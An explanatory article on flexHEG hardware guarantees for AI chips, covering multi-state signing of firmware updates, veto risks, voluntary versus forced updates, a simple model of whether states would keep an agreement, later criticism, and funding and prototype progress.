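The table understates the risk if some of the signers are allies. Suppose three of the five belong to a close alliance and always act together, and there is a 10% chance that an attacker controls the alliance. If three signatures are required, a bad update has a 10% chance of passing, the same as with a single signer. If all five are required, the chance is 0.1%, which is still low but 100 times higher than with five independent signers.

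If just two of the five signers are allies who always act together, and the other three are independent, a bad update that needs three signatures passes about 2.8% of the time, compared with 0.86% if all five act independently.

Signers can also make the same mistake without being allies. If all five states keep their keys in the same model of signing device, one flaw might expose every key. If they all rely on the same laboratory to review new firmware, all five could in good faith sign firmware with a flaw that the laboratory missed. Requiring signatures from rival blocs that use different equipment and reviewers would help, though rivals are more likely to refuse to sign.

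### Vetoes as leverage

When every state has to sign, any state can refuse until it gets something in return. Without an extension, its refusal would eventually disable everyone's chips. Aarne and Petrie worry most about a state that has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips, because it could refuse to sign and wait for its rivals' chips to lock.

Under the majority extension, no single state can threaten a shutdown, but a group still can. If an extension needs signatures from two of three approvers, any two states can threaten the third by refusing to sign. Their own chips would also lock, so the threat is most credible if they can bypass the controls or depend less on AI than the third state does.

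Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome a veto. A state behind in AI could use it to demand a share of the benefits or stricter safety rules. They suggest that vetoes might apply only to chips for AI research and development, while chips that run finished models revert to the baseline. A dispute between governments would then be less likely to shut down AI services that people rely on.

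A veto also lets the least cautious state decide how strict the rules are. If the others want to lower the 500-server limit as training becomes more efficient, that state can block the change by refusing to sign it.

### Secret extensions

Suppose all five states agree to lower the limit from 500 servers to 400. If one signature is enough for an extension, one state could secretly sign an extension of the old firmware and use it in a hidden data centre. The cards there could not detect that newer rules existed. Aarne and Petrie consider three remedies.

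Requiring a majority for extensions means that the cheating state needs accomplices, but it also makes a deadlock more likely.

The states could also rely on attestation and rollback protection. But a government can claim that some of its cards were lost in transit and so can't report. The other states might then refuse to license those cards, which would stop the cards from working in a hidden data centre if the licence checks were secure.

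The third remedy is to give each state a signing device that would number everything it signed and would not sign two updates for the same period. This seems promising because it would prevent the fraud instead of detecting it later, but nobody has worked out the details. The other states would also need to be sure that no copy of the key existed outside the device.

A state can gain a smaller advantage without fraud by installing the new firmware as late as possible. Its clusters could keep using 500 servers for up to three months after its rivals had dropped to 400. Shorter lifetimes would reduce this gap, but the states would have to agree more often.

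### Rules aimed at one state

If four of five signatures are enough, four states can approve a rule that slows down a type of AI chip used mainly by the fifth, which has no veto. An approved list would make it easier to target the fifth state, because it names individual servers and the four could remove that state's machines.

Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason, and therefore focus on unanimous approval. The states could also have different numbers of votes. If a change needed seven of ten votes, a state with four could block it alone. A state unsure whether it would be in the majority might accept a system without vetoes, since that system would also restrain a state that became too powerful.

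### Limits on future rules

Sharing control would be safer if the devices could permanently rule out certain changes. Dalrymple's original plan depended on this. In *flexHEG*, a talk on the idea, he wanted the approvers to be able to give up some of their powers irreversibly, so that their promises would be credible. The owner should also be able to trust that the hardware has no secret shutdown mechanism.

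In the overview, Dalrymple and his co-authors doubt that early flexHEGs could do this. The permanent code would need precise definitions of terms such as "backdoor" and would have to apply them to software that hadn't been written yet. A numerical limit, such as a cap on how many approved servers an update may remove, should be easier, but it couldn't ensure that a rule was fair.

A one-way ratchet, another fairly simple limit, allows the rules to become looser but never stricter. Aarne and Petrie point out that voluntary updates have much the same effect, because owners will install only the updates that benefit them. A ratchet might be suitable after a serious AI accident, when governments could forbid all large training runs and then permit particular kinds as they learned more. But if the rule were a limit of 500 servers, governments could not lower the limit as training became more efficient.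 Owners could also refuse security fixes.

In the talk, Davidad also wanted rule changes to be possible much more often than the reports describe, perhaps every 10 minutes, so that governments could respond to an AI catastrophe. That would allow about 13,000 updates in three months. Five governments can't review new firmware in 10 minutes, so they would have to agree in advance on emergency measures, such as cutting all clusters to 16 servers.

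### Voluntary or forced updates

All these dangers are much smaller if the approvers can't force anyone to update. Under a voluntary scheme, the states publish new firmware and each owner decides whether to install it. The cards report which version they are running. If a company keeps the version that allows 500 servers after the states lower the limit to 400, the other states can see this and impose sanctions or leave the agreement.

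*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* says that devices used only for verification would give states no coercive power they didn't already have. This is mostly right, since an owner could refuse to report and its chips would still work. But the owner's own government could make reporting compulsory, and Aarne and Petrie accept that a ready-made system would make it somewhat easier to demand this.

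The overview also describes a compromise in which owners bind themselves. A company could commit its cards to the 500-server limit for a year, with no way to cancel, and the cards could prove this to others. Rivals could make matching commitments and renew them well before they expired, so that if one company failed to renew, the others would have some warning. No outside group would need the power to change the rules on anyone's cards.

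Forced updates are stronger, because a state can't abandon the rules overnight. It might still abandon them gradually by making chips without guarantee processors. But if a state finds a flaw that lets it free its own chips, other states' chips remain restricted. If updates need unanimous approval, that state can also veto the repair. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone might make forced updates unacceptable to major states.

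They use a simple model of two rival powers to compare the options. The value of keeping the agreement is 1, and the value of winning an AI race is V. If the race has a probability c of ending in catastrophe, and the first state to break the agreement wins with probability p if there is no catastrophe, cheating doesn't pay as long as

V × (1 − c) × p < 1.

With V = 1.5 and c = 0.1, the agreement is stable if p is below about 0.74, and with V = 2, p has to be below 0.56. A voluntary scheme keeps p fairly low because the other side can respond as soon as it detects cheating. Under forced rules, the other side would have to find a way to unlock its own chips before it could respond.

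The model assumes that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe. If losing were worth half as much as keeping the agreement, the first limit would fall from 0.74 to 0.61, so the model may overstate how stable agreements are. But the argument for voluntary schemes depends on detecting violations quickly, not on the exact numbers, and quick detection is difficult if the cheating happens in an undeclared data centre.

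### Criticism since 2025

Ansari notes that a single guarantee processor is easier to protect than thousands of small circuits spread across a chip, but creates a single point of failure. Ansari also says nobody has addressed how much passing all of a chip's data through it would reduce performance. Petrie and Aarne do estimate the overhead of encryption, but checking the data against complicated rules could take much more work. Enforcing an approved list should take relatively little computation, since the card mainly has to check identities when servers connect.

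Ansari also asks what should happen when a signer doesn't respond. The majority extension partly solves this for rule changes. It doesn't help with proposals that need several governments to approve each large training run, because there is no earlier approval to extend.

Methods for training over slow connections are also improving, so a rule that only limits bandwidth between clusters may stop working. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. An approved list that blocks all traffic between unapproved servers would be more robust, but every cluster needs some outside connection, and the data could travel through it.

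*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) questions whether such devices would reassure a rival even if they worked. A state might use them to prove that its AI had no obviously threatening abilities, but the same AI could still speed up research in general, including research that led to new weapons. This is a serious problem for rules about particular abilities, but less so for a limit on cluster size, which restricts every kind of training.

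*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) is more favourable to flexHEG because anyone from a chip's owner to a group of states could set the rules, which avoids a single central authority. But it warns that older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees, and treats flexHEG as one of several layers of protection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the devices "conceptual" and recommends working on chip licences and fixed groups of chips at the same time. That seems sensible, because both are simpler and could later become part of a flexHEG.

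### Money and prototypes

Progress appears to be slower than the first supporters hoped. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), the memo that launched the idea in August, predicted that a concentrated effort could produce compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. Later that year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) described a grant round for this work, funded by the investor Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson. Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* offered another $2 million to $10 million for work on a wider range of devices, including building secure enclosures and trying to break them.

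Petrie and Aarne mention one existing prototype, which measures an AI chip's power use in fine detail. The readings could help identify the kind of work a chip is doing, and they are hard to fake without altering the hardware. But a device that measures power from outside the data path can't stop traffic to server 501. In April 2026, Ansari still described flexHEG as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype.

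Petrie and Aarne estimate that a version based on a network card would take $10 million to $100 million in research. They divide the work into four projects: a tamper-evident enclosure, a trustworthy processor, an accurate record of what the AI chips compute, and software that checks this record against the rules. If the parts fitted easily into existing data centres, deployment could follow in two to four years. They wanted large-scale deployment by 2027 because data centres built this decade may still be used to train AI models after 2030.
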